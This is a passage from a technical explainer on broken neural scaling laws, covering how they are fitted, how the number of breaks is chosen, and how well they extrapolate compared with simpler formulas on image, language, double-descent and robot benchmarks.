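Adding 1 to each value before taking logs hardly matters for a language model's loss, which is usually between 2 and 4, but it matters a great deal for an error rate that falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Because the fit squares each miss, a 10 per cent miss at the bottom of that curve counts about 1,100 times less than the same miss at the top. The lowest error rates on a falling curve come from the largest scales, so the fit gives the least weight to the end where extrapolation begins. The 2026 paper by Caballero and colleagues replaces the 1 with 10^(−16), which removes the problem for any realistic error rate.

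### Choosing the number of breaks

Adding a break can never make the best possible fit worse, because setting its c to zero switches it off. Fit error therefore can't be used to choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest points available for fitting as a validation set. They suggest fitting the remaining points with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, and keeping the number that best predicts the validation set. The points held out for the final test are not used in this choice.

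This rule selects a formula by how well it extrapolates, whereas the AIC and BIC scores that Epoch AI used measure how well it fits, with a penalty for extra constants. The rule also helps with breaks too slight to see by eye. Its weakness is that the choice depends on a few points, often one or two, at the end of the curve. If a break lies among those points, none of the candidates was fitted to data beyond it, and the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

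### Cropping old breaks

A validation set can also show how much of the early data to discard. Suppose a curve has a sharp break at small scale and a gradual one later. Fitting both breaks takes nine constants. Discarding the points up to and around the sharp break leaves a curve with one break, which takes six. This loses little if several points remain, because the later points can determine the height and slope of the later segments on their own.

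Cropping early points hurts extrapolation when few points lie beyond the last break. Caballero and colleagues give an example from distillation, where a language model learns to imitate the answers that a model gives with a helpful prompt. Only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and a single point can't determine a slope. The fit still extrapolated well because the earlier points fixed the first segment, leaving less for the last point to determine. Points before a gradual break also show part of the bend.

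Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested cropping independently in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They obtained the BNSL code, but it contained no rules for choosing the number of breaks or the crop point, and they got no reply to their follow-up questions. They built their own version from the BNSL paper's description. It tried two sizes of validation set and, whenever it chose at least one break, five evenly spaced crop points. The table gives the RMSLE on held-out points.

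| Validation set | Cropping | Image classification | Language | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last 10% of points | no | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0468 |
| final point only | no | 0.0432 | 0.0186* | 0.0379 |
| last 10% of points | yes | 0.0576 | 0.0231 | 0.0477 |
| final point only | yes | 0.0571 | 0.0228* | 0.0987 |

\* Some fits failed, and the average leaves them out.

Cropping raised the error in all six comparisons, though only slightly in two of them, and failed fits make a third comparison hard to interpret. One likely reason is that the crop point must also be chosen using the same few validation points. These results are averages, so cropping may still help on a curve with an obvious sharp break far below the data of interest. Neither validation set size was consistently better, so two researchers following the same description could choose different sizes and get different forecasts.

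### Constants against data points

A BNSL with one break has six constants, and some published fits use barely more points than that. The GPT-3 paper reported results for eight model sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the seven smallest and held out the largest, so they had only one more point than constants. Setting aside another point to choose the number of breaks would leave six points for six constants.

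The paper's plot of performance against context length, the amount of text a model reads at once, has only four points, from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Every plot in the paper holds out at least one point, so at most three were available for fitting. Even a power law with a floor, which has three constants, can usually pass through three points exactly. A good prediction of the fourth point therefore does little to show whether the curve has a break.

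Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that results vary more between training runs when the horizontal axis shows model size, and that seven points would be far too few on many other tasks. They chose the GPT-3 plots as examples of tasks where the variation was small enough for seven points to suffice.

A fit is underdetermined when very different sets of constants match the points equally well. This can happen even with more points than constants, because some constants have nearly opposite effects, usually the floor, the last exponent and the break width. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the raw error y is the local exponent multiplied by (1 − a/y), where a is the floor, so a steep power law above a high floor can look like a shallow power law with no floor. The floor also flattens the curve as scale grows, but a gradual break that is still steepening can cancel this.

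Two invented curves show how closely a curve with a floor and a break can resemble a plain power law. Curve A is a plain power law with exponent 0.2 and no floor. Curve B has a floor of 0.1 and an exponent that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 through a break of width 0.625. Scale is measured relative to B's break location d.

| x/d | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 0.32 | 0.252 | 0.251 |
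| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3.2 | 0.159 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.111 |

Curves A and B differ by less than 1 per cent over a 32-fold range of scale. At 100 times the break location, B's error is 39 per cent higher than A's, and as scale grows without limit, A's error goes to zero while B's levels off at 0.1. More measurements within the 32-fold range would distinguish the curves only if the noise were well below 1 per cent, but a single measurement at a much larger scale would be enough.

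The plain power law has a milder form of this problem. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that the estimate of the floor is tied to the estimates of the height and slope. Even when the floor is known, the uncertainty of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data.

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise without adding scales. For a task of adding four-digit numbers, Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, which should cut the random error by a factor of about 30. This was practical because each run took less than two hours on one GPU, but large language models take too much compute to train that many times.

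### Noise mistaken for a break

Suppose the true error is 0.5·x^(−0.1) with no floor, where x is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. Seven models, each twice as large as the last, run from x = 1 to x = 64. The first five measurements lie exactly on the curve. The sixth and seventh should be 0.354 and 0.330, but both come out at 0.365.

These two measurements are off by 1.1 and 3.5 percentage points. Misses of this size are ordinary, because the standard error of a score near this level is about 2.7 points on a test of 300 questions, the minimum for the Inverse Scaling Prize.

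A BNSL with one break can pass through all seven points. With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = −0.1 and any width below about 0.1, it follows the true curve up to about x = 23 and is flat after that. The best power law without a break misses the points by up to 4 per cent.

| x | True error | Measured | Fit without a break | Fit with one break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.379 |
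| 32 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| 64 | 0.330 | 0.365 | 0.350 | 0.365 |
| 640 | 0.262 | | 0.290 | 0.365 |
| 6,400 | 0.208 | | 0.241 | 0.365 |

The fit with a break matches the data better, but its forecast is worse. At a hundred times the size of the largest model, it predicts an error 75 per cent too high, compared with 16 per cent for the fit without a break. It suggests that the error stops falling as models grow, when the true error would still fall by more than a third.

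Choosing the number of breaks with a validation point doesn't prevent this. Fitted to the first six points, the power law without a break predicts 0.337 for the seventh. With one break, the curve bends somewhere between x = 16 and x = 32 to reach the sixth point, but six points don't determine where. If the bend is at 16, the prediction for the seventh point is 0.352. If it is at 23, the prediction is 0.364, and if it is at 30, it is 0.480. The measured value is 0.365, so validation selects the fit with a break unless the search puts the bend very close to 32. If the seventh measurement had been slightly low instead, at 0.32, validation would have selected the fit without a break.

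Caballero and colleagues suspect a similar cause for some of their own poor extrapolations on Caltech101, an image-recognition test, and BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks. Judging by eye, they think these extrapolations failed because the data stop near or before a break, and that too few points for the program to tell a real break from noise made the problem worse.

### Penalties and repeated starts

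The unified law can have 47 constants, too many for a grid search, since even two candidates per constant would give about 140 trillion combinations. In 2026, Caballero and colleagues instead started from 20 random sets of constants and ran each for 20,000 steps, using an optimiser designed for training neural networks. They kept the result with the lowest error on the points used for fitting.

They also added a penalty on the exponents, which discourages steep slopes and large changes of slope unless they clearly improve the fit. They then minimise the mean squared log error plus λ times the sum of the squared exponents, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the squared exponents add up to 0.020 with the break and 0.0066 without it, while the mean squared log error is zero with the break and 0.00056 without it. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.0010 with the break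 and 0.0009 without it. The curve that passes through every point no longer has the lowest total, so the fitted curve would have a weaker break or none.

A validation set made up of the largest points is used to choose λ and the number of breaks. When several quantities vary at once, "largest" is ambiguous, so the rule is that no fitting point may exceed a validation point in every quantity. Once λ and the number of breaks are chosen, the curve is refitted with the validation points included.

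The random start is the only choice made without the validation set. The number of breaks and λ change how flexible the formula is, so they have to be compared on points that weren't used in the fit. All 20 starts are used to minimize the same function, so the one with the lowest fitting error is best.

Choosing the penalty's strength still requires a reliable validation set. In the seven-point example, the misleading seventh measurement would favour a weak penalty, just as it favoured the break.

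### A range of forecasts instead of one curve

Least squares returns a single curve, even when others fit nearly as well. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a description of which curves are plausible before any measurement. It then weights each curve by how well it matches the points. The forecast is the spread of the weighted curves, which is wide when several different curves fit the points well.

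One fitting method is to sample many sets of constants in proportion to how well they fit. Lee and colleagues argue that this works poorly for curves that turn, because the squared error has several low points and a sensible prior for all the constants is hard to write down. They instead trained a neural network, called a prior-data fitted network, to do the calculation. This method needs only a way to generate plausible curves.

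For training, a program draws a random curve from the prior, adds noise and cuts it at some scale. The network takes the points below the cut and predicts a probability distribution over 1,000 narrow bins for the error at each scale above it. Training adjusts the network to put more probability on the values that the curve takes. Many training curves look alike below the cut but differ above it, so the network does best by reproducing the spread of their continuations. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 1.6 million artificial curves in about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The trained network can fit a new set of measurements in a single pass, with no search and no separate choice of the number of breaks.

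The prior contains three families of curves.

| Family | Breaks | Course of the error | Where the cut may fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | none | falls along an M3 or M4 curve | anywhere |
| Down-Down | 1 to 3 | falls throughout, along a new M3 or M4 curve after each break | in the last segment |
| Down-Up-Down | 2 | falls, rises, falls | in the second or third segment |

The segments join end to end, so the breaks have no width constant. The curves' error mostly lies between 0 and 1, and the added noise is typically about 0.02, close to the noise on a 300-question test. The network can therefore treat two high points at the end of a curve as noise, while least squares with a free break cannot weigh that possibility.

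The strongest assumption, in the last column of the table, is that a training curve never breaks again if its error is falling when the measurements stop. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately, because almost anything could happen after an unseen break, and allowing for one would make the ranges too wide and the predictions poor. The ranges therefore cover uncertainty about the current segment but not the chance that a new one begins.

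Among the curves used to train the network, every one whose error is rising when the measurements stop later turns down. This suits double descent but rules out inverse scaling that never recovers. A BNSL fitted by least squares instead continues the rise indefinitely. None of the families of training curves starts with a rise, although U-shaped scaling does when plotted as error.

Lee and colleagues set the prior's numbers by hand so that the artificial curves looked like real ones from various domains. This is a reasonable way to build a prior, but it gives the method some information in advance about the curves it will be applied to, and a new kind of curve could be unlike any the prior covers.

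A forecast's uncertainty range can also help choose the next experiment. Lee and colleagues trained a second version of the network to fill gaps as well as extrapolate. The procedure starts with four measurements, adds one at the scale where the network's prediction is least certain, and repeats. This rule ignores cost, and in a real scaling study the least certain scale will often be the largest and most expensive.

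## How accurately does the broken power law extrapolate?

Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL by fitting it to the smaller-scale points of each curve and comparing its forecasts with the held-out larger-scale points. BNSL beat the four earlier formulas on about seven in ten curves. Most of that lead disappeared when another team repeated the test with its own BNSL fits, and simpler formulas often did as well or better in other tests. BNSL has its clearest advantage on curves that reverse direction.

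### How the tests score a forecast

Most of these tests use RMSLE, the measure of typical relative error. For N held-out points with measured values y and predicted values ŷ, it is

RMSLE = √( Σ (ln y − ln ŷ)² / N ).

Since ln y − ln ŷ is the logarithm of y/ŷ, the score depends only on that ratio. A prediction of twice the true value therefore scores the same as a prediction of half the true value. For small errors, the score is close to the relative error, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to being off by a factor of 1.22.

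The RMSLE squares the log errors, which gives large errors extra weight. If a formula misses one held-out point by 1 per cent and another by 7 per cent, the RMSLE is about 0.05, or 5 per cent, although the average error is 4 per cent.

RMSLE also ignores the absolute size of an error, because it depends only on the ratio of the predicted value to the true one. Predicting an error rate of 0.21 when the truth is 0.20 scores 0.049, and so does predicting 0.021 when the truth is 0.020, although the first prediction is off by a percentage point and the second by a tenth of one. Language-model loss changes little in relative terms (a fall from 3.5 to 3.0 is only 0.15 on this scale), so every formula gets a low RMSLE on it. Scores are therefore comparable between formulas on the same curve, but not between an error rate and a loss.

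### The benchmark

The test data are scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released with their paper on M4. The image part has 72 curves, one for each combination of six networks, four tests and three numbers of labelled examples per class (5, 10 or 25). The networks are a smaller and a larger version of three designs: BiT, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer for images; and MLP-Mixer, which uses only fully connected layers. The tests are ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Birds 200 (200 bird species) and Caltech101 (objects in 101 categories). Each curve shows error rate against the number of JFT-300M images used in pretraining.

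The language part has 20 curves, also plotted against the amount of training data. Ten come from BIG-Bench tasks, five show the upstream loss of language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, and five show the loss of translation models. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL and got the errors for M1 to M4 from Alabdulmohsin's team.

| Formula | Best on image curves | Best on language curves |
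|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 of 72 (2.78%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| M2 | 3 (4.17%) | 1 (5%) |
| M3 | 7 (9.72%) | 2 (10%) |
| M4 | 10 (13.89%) | 0 |
| BNSL | 50 (69.44%) | 15 (75%) |

Several of the small counts involve ties between the simpler formulas, so their order means little. How often BNSL had the lowest error varies a lot between the image tests. It did so on 16 of the 18 curves for Birds 200, 15 for ImageNet, 11 for CIFAR-100 and 8 for Caltech101, with one further tie.

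The rows below were chosen from the 72 to include clear wins, near ties and losses. All numbers are RMSLE, so lower is better.

| Test | Network | Examples per class | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | larger BiT | 25 | 0.1420 | 0.1420 | 0.0667 | 0.0331 | 0.0048 |
| ImageNet | smaller MLP-Mixer | 10 | 0.0934 | 0.0934 | 0.0337 | 0.0232 | 0.0042 |
| ImageNet | smaller BiT | 25 | 0.1170 | 0.1170 | 0.0041 | 0.0184 | 0.0047 |
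| CIFAR-100 | smaller ViT | 5 | 0.0693 | 0.0284 | 0.0388 | 0.0316 | 0.0350 |
| Caltech101 | smaller MLP-Mixer | 5 | 0.2430 | 0.2430 | 0.2350 | 0.0728 | 0.0192 |
| Caltech101 | smaller MLP-Mixer | 10 | 0.1350 | 0.1350 | 0.1350 | 0.1920 | 0.2040 |
| Caltech101 | smaller MLP-Mixer | 25 | 0.0828 | 0.0828 | 0.0828 | 0.1650 | 0.1930 |
| Caltech101 | larger MLP-Mixer | 10 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.1300 | 0.2130 |

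On ImageNet, BNSL extrapolates much more accurately than M4 or a plain power law. For the larger BiT, it misses the held-out error rates by half a per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for M4 and about 14 per cent for a plain power law.

The M1 and M2 columns explain much of this. The two formulas have the same error on 57 of the 72 image curves, almost certainly because the best-fitting floor in M2 was zero. A floor can only flatten a curve on logarithmic axes, so it worsens the fit when the measured curve is getting steeper. The search then sets the floor to zero, and M2 becomes M1. Most of these curves therefore seem to steepen over the fitted range, and M4 and BNSL are best able to fit them.

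### The losses on Caltech101

BNSL's worst results are on Caltech101 with MLP-Mixers. It lost on five of those six curves, with errors between 0.15 and 0.21. Its average error on the five was 0.18, compared with 0.14 for M4 and 0.12 for the plain power law. These five curves account for about two-fifths of BNSL's total error over all 72.

Caballero and colleagues attribute the poor extrapolations to fitting data that stop near or before a break. A straight line is the safer guess in that situation, which is consistent with M1's good results.

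This explanation came after the results, and it doesn't easily show in advance which forecasts will fail. On Caltech101, BNSL had one of its best results and two of its worst with the smaller MLP-Mixer. It had about a quarter of M4's error with 5 examples per class but was the least accurate of the five formulas with 10. Someone with only the small-scale points would have had little reason to trust one forecast more than the other.

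BNSL's losses on language tasks were milder, with one exception. On a BIG-Bench unit conversion task with one solved example in the prompt, BNSL's error was 0.0107, about seven times M3's 0.0015. With two solved examples, BNSL was slightly more accurate than M3.

### How large is the advantage?

Counting wins gives small and large margins equal weight. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller ViT and 25 examples, BNSL's error was 0.0214 and M2's was 0.0219. On Caltech101 with the larger BiT and 5 examples, BNSL's error was 0.019 and M4's was 0.165. Five of the 15 language wins were by less than 10 per cent.

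Caballero and colleagues changed their claim about how much more accurately BNSL extrapolates as they revised the paper. In an early workshop abstract, they wrote that its extrapolations were often "an order of magnitude more accurate" than those of other formulas. In the abstract for the workshop's proceedings, they reported that its error was on average 0.86 times that of the previous best method. They replaced the number with "considerably more accurate" in the 2023 conference version, and the latest version keeps that phrase.

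The latest tables give some support to each claim. BNSL often reduced the error tenfold on ImageNet compared with the plain power law. Compared with the best rival on each curve, it did so on only one of the 92 curves, for a translation model whose error fell from 0.0205 to 0.0014.

That result probably depends on a single held-out point, because the published margin is exactly zero for all five translation curves. The margin measures how much the squared errors vary between the held-out points of one curve.

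On average, BNSL's improvement over M4 is useful but much smaller than tenfold. Over the 72 image curves, the mean RMSLE is 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4, a ratio of 0.76. Leaving out Caltech101 lowers the ratio to 0.64.

### When another team fitted the curves

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025. On M4, their average errors almost exactly match the averages of those Caballero and colleagues published, so the two teams evidently scored the same held-out points. For BNSL, Lee and colleagues needed their own fits and, as the previous section described, their own rules for choosing the number of breaks. The table's "published" column averages the errors that Caballero and colleagues reported.

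| Curves | Number | M4 | BNSL, published | BNSL, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18 | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
| Birds 200 | 18 | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| Caltech101 | 18 | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| All image curves | 72 | 0.0415 | 0.0316 | 0.0406 |
| Translation loss | 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| Language-model loss | 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
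| BIG-Bench | 10 | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |

The refitted BNSL has a higher error than the published one in every group, by about a fifth on Caltech101 and by a factor of two or more on ImageNet, language-model loss and BIG-Bench. BNSL's lead over M4 on the image curves shrinks from 24 per cent to 2 per cent. M4 beats the refitted BNSL on CIFAR-100, Caltech101, language-model loss and BIG-Bench. Even the plain power law does better on BIG-Bench, with an error of 0.0148.

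Both columns use the same formula, so the gap must come from the fitting, meaning the search for the constants, the number of breaks and the points discarded at small scale. Caballero and colleagues knew the formula well and may have fitted it better. Their choices may also have suited the held-out points more than an automatic rule would, which can happen unintentionally when someone picks settings curve by curve with the full plot in view. They describe a validation set as one way to choose the number of breaks but don't list the choice made for each curve, so we can't tell from the tables which explanation is right. For a newcomer who has only the paper's description, the refitted column is the better guide.

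The gap also affects the comparison with the prior-data fitted network, the neural network that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial curves to make forecasts. Its error on the image curves was 0.028, compared with 0.041 for the refitted BNSL. Its lead over the published BNSL fits is small and comes entirely from Caltech101, where it scored 0.051 against their 0.077. The published fits have lower errors than the network on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Birds 200.

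Lee and colleagues also tested on two collections outside the original benchmark. On 24 curves from small language models, each with only seven points, BNSL had an error of 0.030 and M4 had 0.036.

The other collection, ColPret, contains over 1,000 training curves of language models. Lee and colleagues used 192 of them, each with 10 to 1,000 points. BNSL had the highest error of the 12 methods in their main comparison, at 0.100, compared with 0.041 for M4 and 0.073 for the plain power law. This average may reflect a minority of forecasts that went badly wrong, since a spurious break near the end of the data makes a BNSL extrapolate at the wrong slope. That risk matters to anyone forecasting a single curve.

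### Do the breaks themselves help?

Comparing BNSL with M4 mixes the effect of the curve's shape with the difficulty of fitting it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by retraining their network several times, changing only the artificial curves it was trained on. The forecasting method stayed the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the kinds of curve in the training data.

| Artificial curves used in training | Image classification | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
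|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 and M4 curves without breaks | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| the same, with breaks added | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| breaks and rising stretches added | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

Allowing breaks lowered the error by about 16 per cent on image classification and ColPret, made no difference on the language curves, and helped most on double descent. This comparison is better evidence for breaks than the count of wins, because every fit used the same method. It also suggests that BNSL's poor score on ColPret comes from how people fit it, not from the assumption that scaling curves have breaks.

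Allowing the predicted curves to rise cut the extrapolation error on double descent by about a third, but raised it on the language curves from 0.015 to 0.019. The language curves are simple, and a network that can predict a rise will sometimes predict one that doesn't happen, so allowing extra shapes helps only if the data are likely to contain them.

### Curves that turn

M1 to M4 cannot change direction, so BNSL should have its largest advantage on double descent. Caballero and colleagues show two examples, both using the translation networks of Nakkiran and colleagues. The first plots loss against network width and uses a BNSL with two breaks, enough for the loss to fall, rise and fall again. The second plots loss against the number of training samples. By the paper's stated convention, its BNSL has one break, which allows only one change of direction.

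These two examples are weak evidence about accuracy. The paper's text states that every plot has at least one held-out point, but it doesn't give the number of held-out points or the RMSLE for either example. The examples show that BNSL can follow and extrapolate such a curve, but the people who proposed the formula selected both.

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test on 16 double descent curves from the same source, which produced BNSL's strongest independent result. BNSL's error was 0.047, about half of M4's 0.091. M1 and M2 both had errors of 0.114, and M3 had the largest, at 0.133.

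However, the result depends on the fitting rule. One of the four versions that Lee and colleagues tried did slightly worse than M4 on these curves.

Their own network had an even lower error, 0.034. Part of the difference probably comes from curves whose fitted points end during the rise, because the network assumes that a rise always ends and a BNSL does not.

### Very long extrapolations

One plot in the 2022 paper tests a long extrapolation using data from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It shows loss on OpenAI's internal code, in bits per word, against training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL to much smaller models and report that it accurately predicts the loss of a model trained with over 100,000 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit.

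The plot's only held-out point is GPT-4. One point can show that a forecast was close, but not whether the formula is usually close when extrapolating that far, or whether the curve followed the forecast between the fitted points and GPT-4.

A long extrapolation is also easier than it sounds if the curve has a floor. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute removes nine-tenths of the loss above the floor. The remaining loss is mostly the floor, so any formula that estimates the floor well will predict it well. OpenAI had fitted a plain power law to the smaller models alone, and that line also passed close to GPT-4's result. The plot therefore gives no reason to prefer a formula with a break.

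The extrapolations for MLP-Mixers on ImageNet and for the GPT-3 tasks are shorter, with held-out data a little over ten times beyond the fitted data. The GPT-3 extrapolations were made under favorable conditions, since Caballero and colleagues chose tasks with little variation between runs.

The paper also plots more than two dozen other kinds of problem, using other researchers' published results. They include a program learning to play Connect Four, robot arms, speech recognition, forces within molecules and the helpfulness of chat models. These plots support the claim that a smoothly broken power law can describe many different curves. They are weaker evidence that it extrapolates better than other formulas, because most of them show no other formula for comparison.

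Two of the image tests include a rival formula, M3. The curves, based on data from Zhai and colleagues, show the best error rate at each level of pretraining compute. With 10 labelled examples per class, BNSL scored 0.0088 and M3 scored 0.0147. When the networks had further training on ImageNet, the scores were 0.0054 and 0.0057. The published margins of error overlap in both tests.

### Predicting accuracy from loss

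Lourie and colleagues found that many downstream tasks have irregular curves of accuracy against validation loss. Some of the same researchers then tested whether a formula with a break predicts accuracy on those tasks better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares BNSL with neural networks trained to forecast accuracy and with the logistic curve, an S-shaped formula with four constants that researchers often use for such predictions.

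The researchers fitted the logistic curve and BNSL to the relation between loss and accuracy in 144 complete training runs of open language models. The runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 collections of pretraining text. The researchers then tested both fits on new runs: repeats from a different random start, runs on a text collection left out of the fitting, and runs from other model families with up to 12 billion parameters. The score is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy over the last 80 per cent of each new run.

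Hu and colleagues gave both formulas the true loss at each point, whereas a real forecast would have to predict the future loss before turning it into accuracy. This was a considerable advantage over the neural networks, which received only the first 20 per cent of each new run. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The "constant guess" column shows the gap from always predicting the average accuracy in the fitted runs, and the last column is for the best neural network, NeuNeu, which also uses the loss on individual words.

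| Task | Constant guess | Logistic | BNSL | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| SocialIQA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
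| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The logistic curve beat BNSL on six of the ten tasks, but their average errors were almost the same, at 3.6 points for the logistic and 3.5 for BNSL. On MMLU, BNSL did slightly worse than the constant guess. On BoolQ, BNSL beat every other method, but only by a tenth of a point, and the task had no clear trend in Magnusson's data.

Both formulas did much worse on unfamiliar model families, where Hu and colleagues report errors around four times as high as on repeat runs with a new random start. Adding a break can't fix this, because two families with the same loss can have different accuracies, and a single curve gives only one accuracy for each loss.

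A simpler network that used only the run's accuracies so far, not its loss, had an average gap of 2.1 points, much smaller than BNSL's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BNSL, which was not given any of the new run's accuracies. Still, a run's early accuracies apparently predict its later accuracy better than a curve learned from other runs does, even when that curve is given the true future loss.

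This tests whether one fitted relation carries over to new models. It doesn't show how well BNSL would extrapolate when fitted to the start of a single run, which is the task in the 2022 benchmark.

### A test on robot models

*RoboJEPA* (2026) compares BNSL and UNSL with two simpler formulas on networks that predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. The error is the average difference between predicted and actual features of the scene over the next nine steps. The networks have 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and their training compute ranges from 2×10^19 to 9.5×10^22 operations. The team fitted the formulas to 47 checkpoints (saved versions) of networks with up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of 33 held-out checkpoints, 21 from a 4-billion-parameter network and 12 from an 8-billion-parameter network.

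One rival is M2, the power law with a floor. The other is what the researchers call a second-order power law,

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C),

where L is the error, C the compute and E the floor. Here the exponent itself changes with scale. On logarithmic axes, after subtracting the floor, the curve is a parabola instead of a straight line, and the local exponent, 2γ·ln C − α, rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The formula has no break at all.

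The table shows the mean absolute error, in thousandths, on the held-out checkpoints. DROID consists of recordings of a real robot arm, and RoboCasa consists of simulated kitchens.

| Formula | Constants | DROID | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSL, one break in each term | 19 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL had roughly half the error of M2 on both tests, which is further evidence that the curves bend. The second-order law was more accurate than BNSL and has two fewer constants. UNSL was more accurate than the laws it was compared with on most of the tasks in its creators' benchmark, but here it was less accurate than BNSL on both tests and than M2 on RoboCasa.

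All these prediction errors are small. The fits put the floor at roughly 0.2 on DROID, so even M2 was wrong by no more than about 1 per cent of the total error. But the test is narrower than it looks, because the 33 held-out checkpoints come from only two sizes of network. Checkpoints of the same size also share most of their training, because the team ran the long first stage once and then finished training from several intermediate points. For the same number of training steps, the 8-billion-parameter network uses less than four times the compute of the largest network in the fit.

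The researchers chose the second-order law because it did best on the held-out checkpoints, so those checkpoints no longer give an independent estimate of its accuracy. The task was also harder for UNSL, which predicts each checkpoint's error from its model size and amount of data, whereas the other formulas predict only the lowest error reachable for a given total compute.

The fitted constants show how BNSL followed the curves. On DROID, the break is at 3×10^19 operations, near the bottom of the measured range. Nearly all the checkpoints therefore lie beyond it, where the curve is close to an ordinary power law with a floor.

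On RoboCasa, the fit puts the break at 2.6×10^36 operations, about 27 trillion times the compute of the largest training run. Past the break, the exponent would eventually rise by about 25,000, which cannot describe any real network. In the measured range, far below the break, the bracket in the BNSL formula is almost exactly exp(−k·C^0.32), where C is compute and k is a constant. The bracket multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 0.78 at the lowest compute and by 0.02 at the highest.

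The RoboCasa data contain no break that the fit could locate. The search used the far edge of an enormous, spurious break to approximate a steadily steepening curve, which the second-order law describes directly. A good BNSL forecast is therefore not evidence of a break at the fitted location, and the fitted d and c₁ can be meaningless even when the predictions are accurate to about 1 per cent.

The second-order law also has limits. With the constants fitted to DROID, its local exponent rises from 0.14 at the smallest compute to 0.53 at the largest, and it would keep rising indefinitely. The exponent is zero at about 9×10^17 operations, and below that the formula wrongly predicts that error increases with compute. The smallest network in the study used about 20 times as much compute, so the data don't include that range.

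## Can a fit made before a break predict the break?

A fit can predict a break that the data have not reached only if the break is wide, the measurements come fairly close to it, and the noise is very low. Every smooth break in a BNSL slightly changes the curve at smaller scales, but this change shrinks very quickly as the break gets sharper, and for a sharp break no realistic number of training runs would reveal it.

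### The objection and the reply

In a 2022 online discussion of an interview with Ethan Caballero, first author of the BNSL paper, one reader objected that the formula fits the scaling already seen but gives no way to tell when the next break will come. Another accepted the formula as valid but doubted that it narrowed down the possible futures much.

Each break in a broken neural scaling law (BNSL) has its own exponent change c, location d and width f, and nothing in the equation ties these constants to those of earlier breaks. Suppose a fitted BNSL matches every measurement up to scale m, and we add a bracket for another break at 2m, with a width of 0.05 and an exponent change of either 0.5 or −0.5. At m, the new bracket changes the error above the floor by about one part in 42 million, so the curve fits as well as before. At 200m, an exponent change of 0.5 makes that error a tenth of the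 original forecast, and a change of −0.5 makes it ten times the forecast. No measurement up to m could show which of the three curves is right.

So the objection holds even if BNSL fits every known curve perfectly. Whenever a curve surprises forecasters, they can add a bracket and the formula will fit again, but their earlier forecast was still wrong. This matters because Caballero and colleagues present BNSL partly as a tool for AI safety. They write that predicting new capabilities could be crucial to developing AI responsibly, and they hope BNSL will help forecast behaviours such as deception.

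Caballero replied that this depends on the width f of the next break. If f is large enough, a fit can predict when the break will occur, though it needs a very large number of seeds (repeat training runs that differ only in random choices such as the starting weights). If f is small enough, it can't. He suggested changing f in the script that draws the paper's example curve, which has two very smooth breaks and one very sharp one. He didn't say how wide a break must be or how many runs are needed, but both can be calculated from the formula.

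### The size of the advance sign

A break of size c at scale d lowers the natural logarithm of the error above the floor, at scale x, by

c·f·ln(1 + (x/d)^(1/f)).

Well below the break, this is close to c·f·(x/d)^(1/f). The width f appears in the exponent, so it has far more influence than the size of the break, c, which is only a multiplier.

The table shows the shift for a break with c = 1. The last two columns give the number of runs needed at one scale for the shift to be twice the standard error of the runs' average, assuming single runs scatter by 1 per cent.

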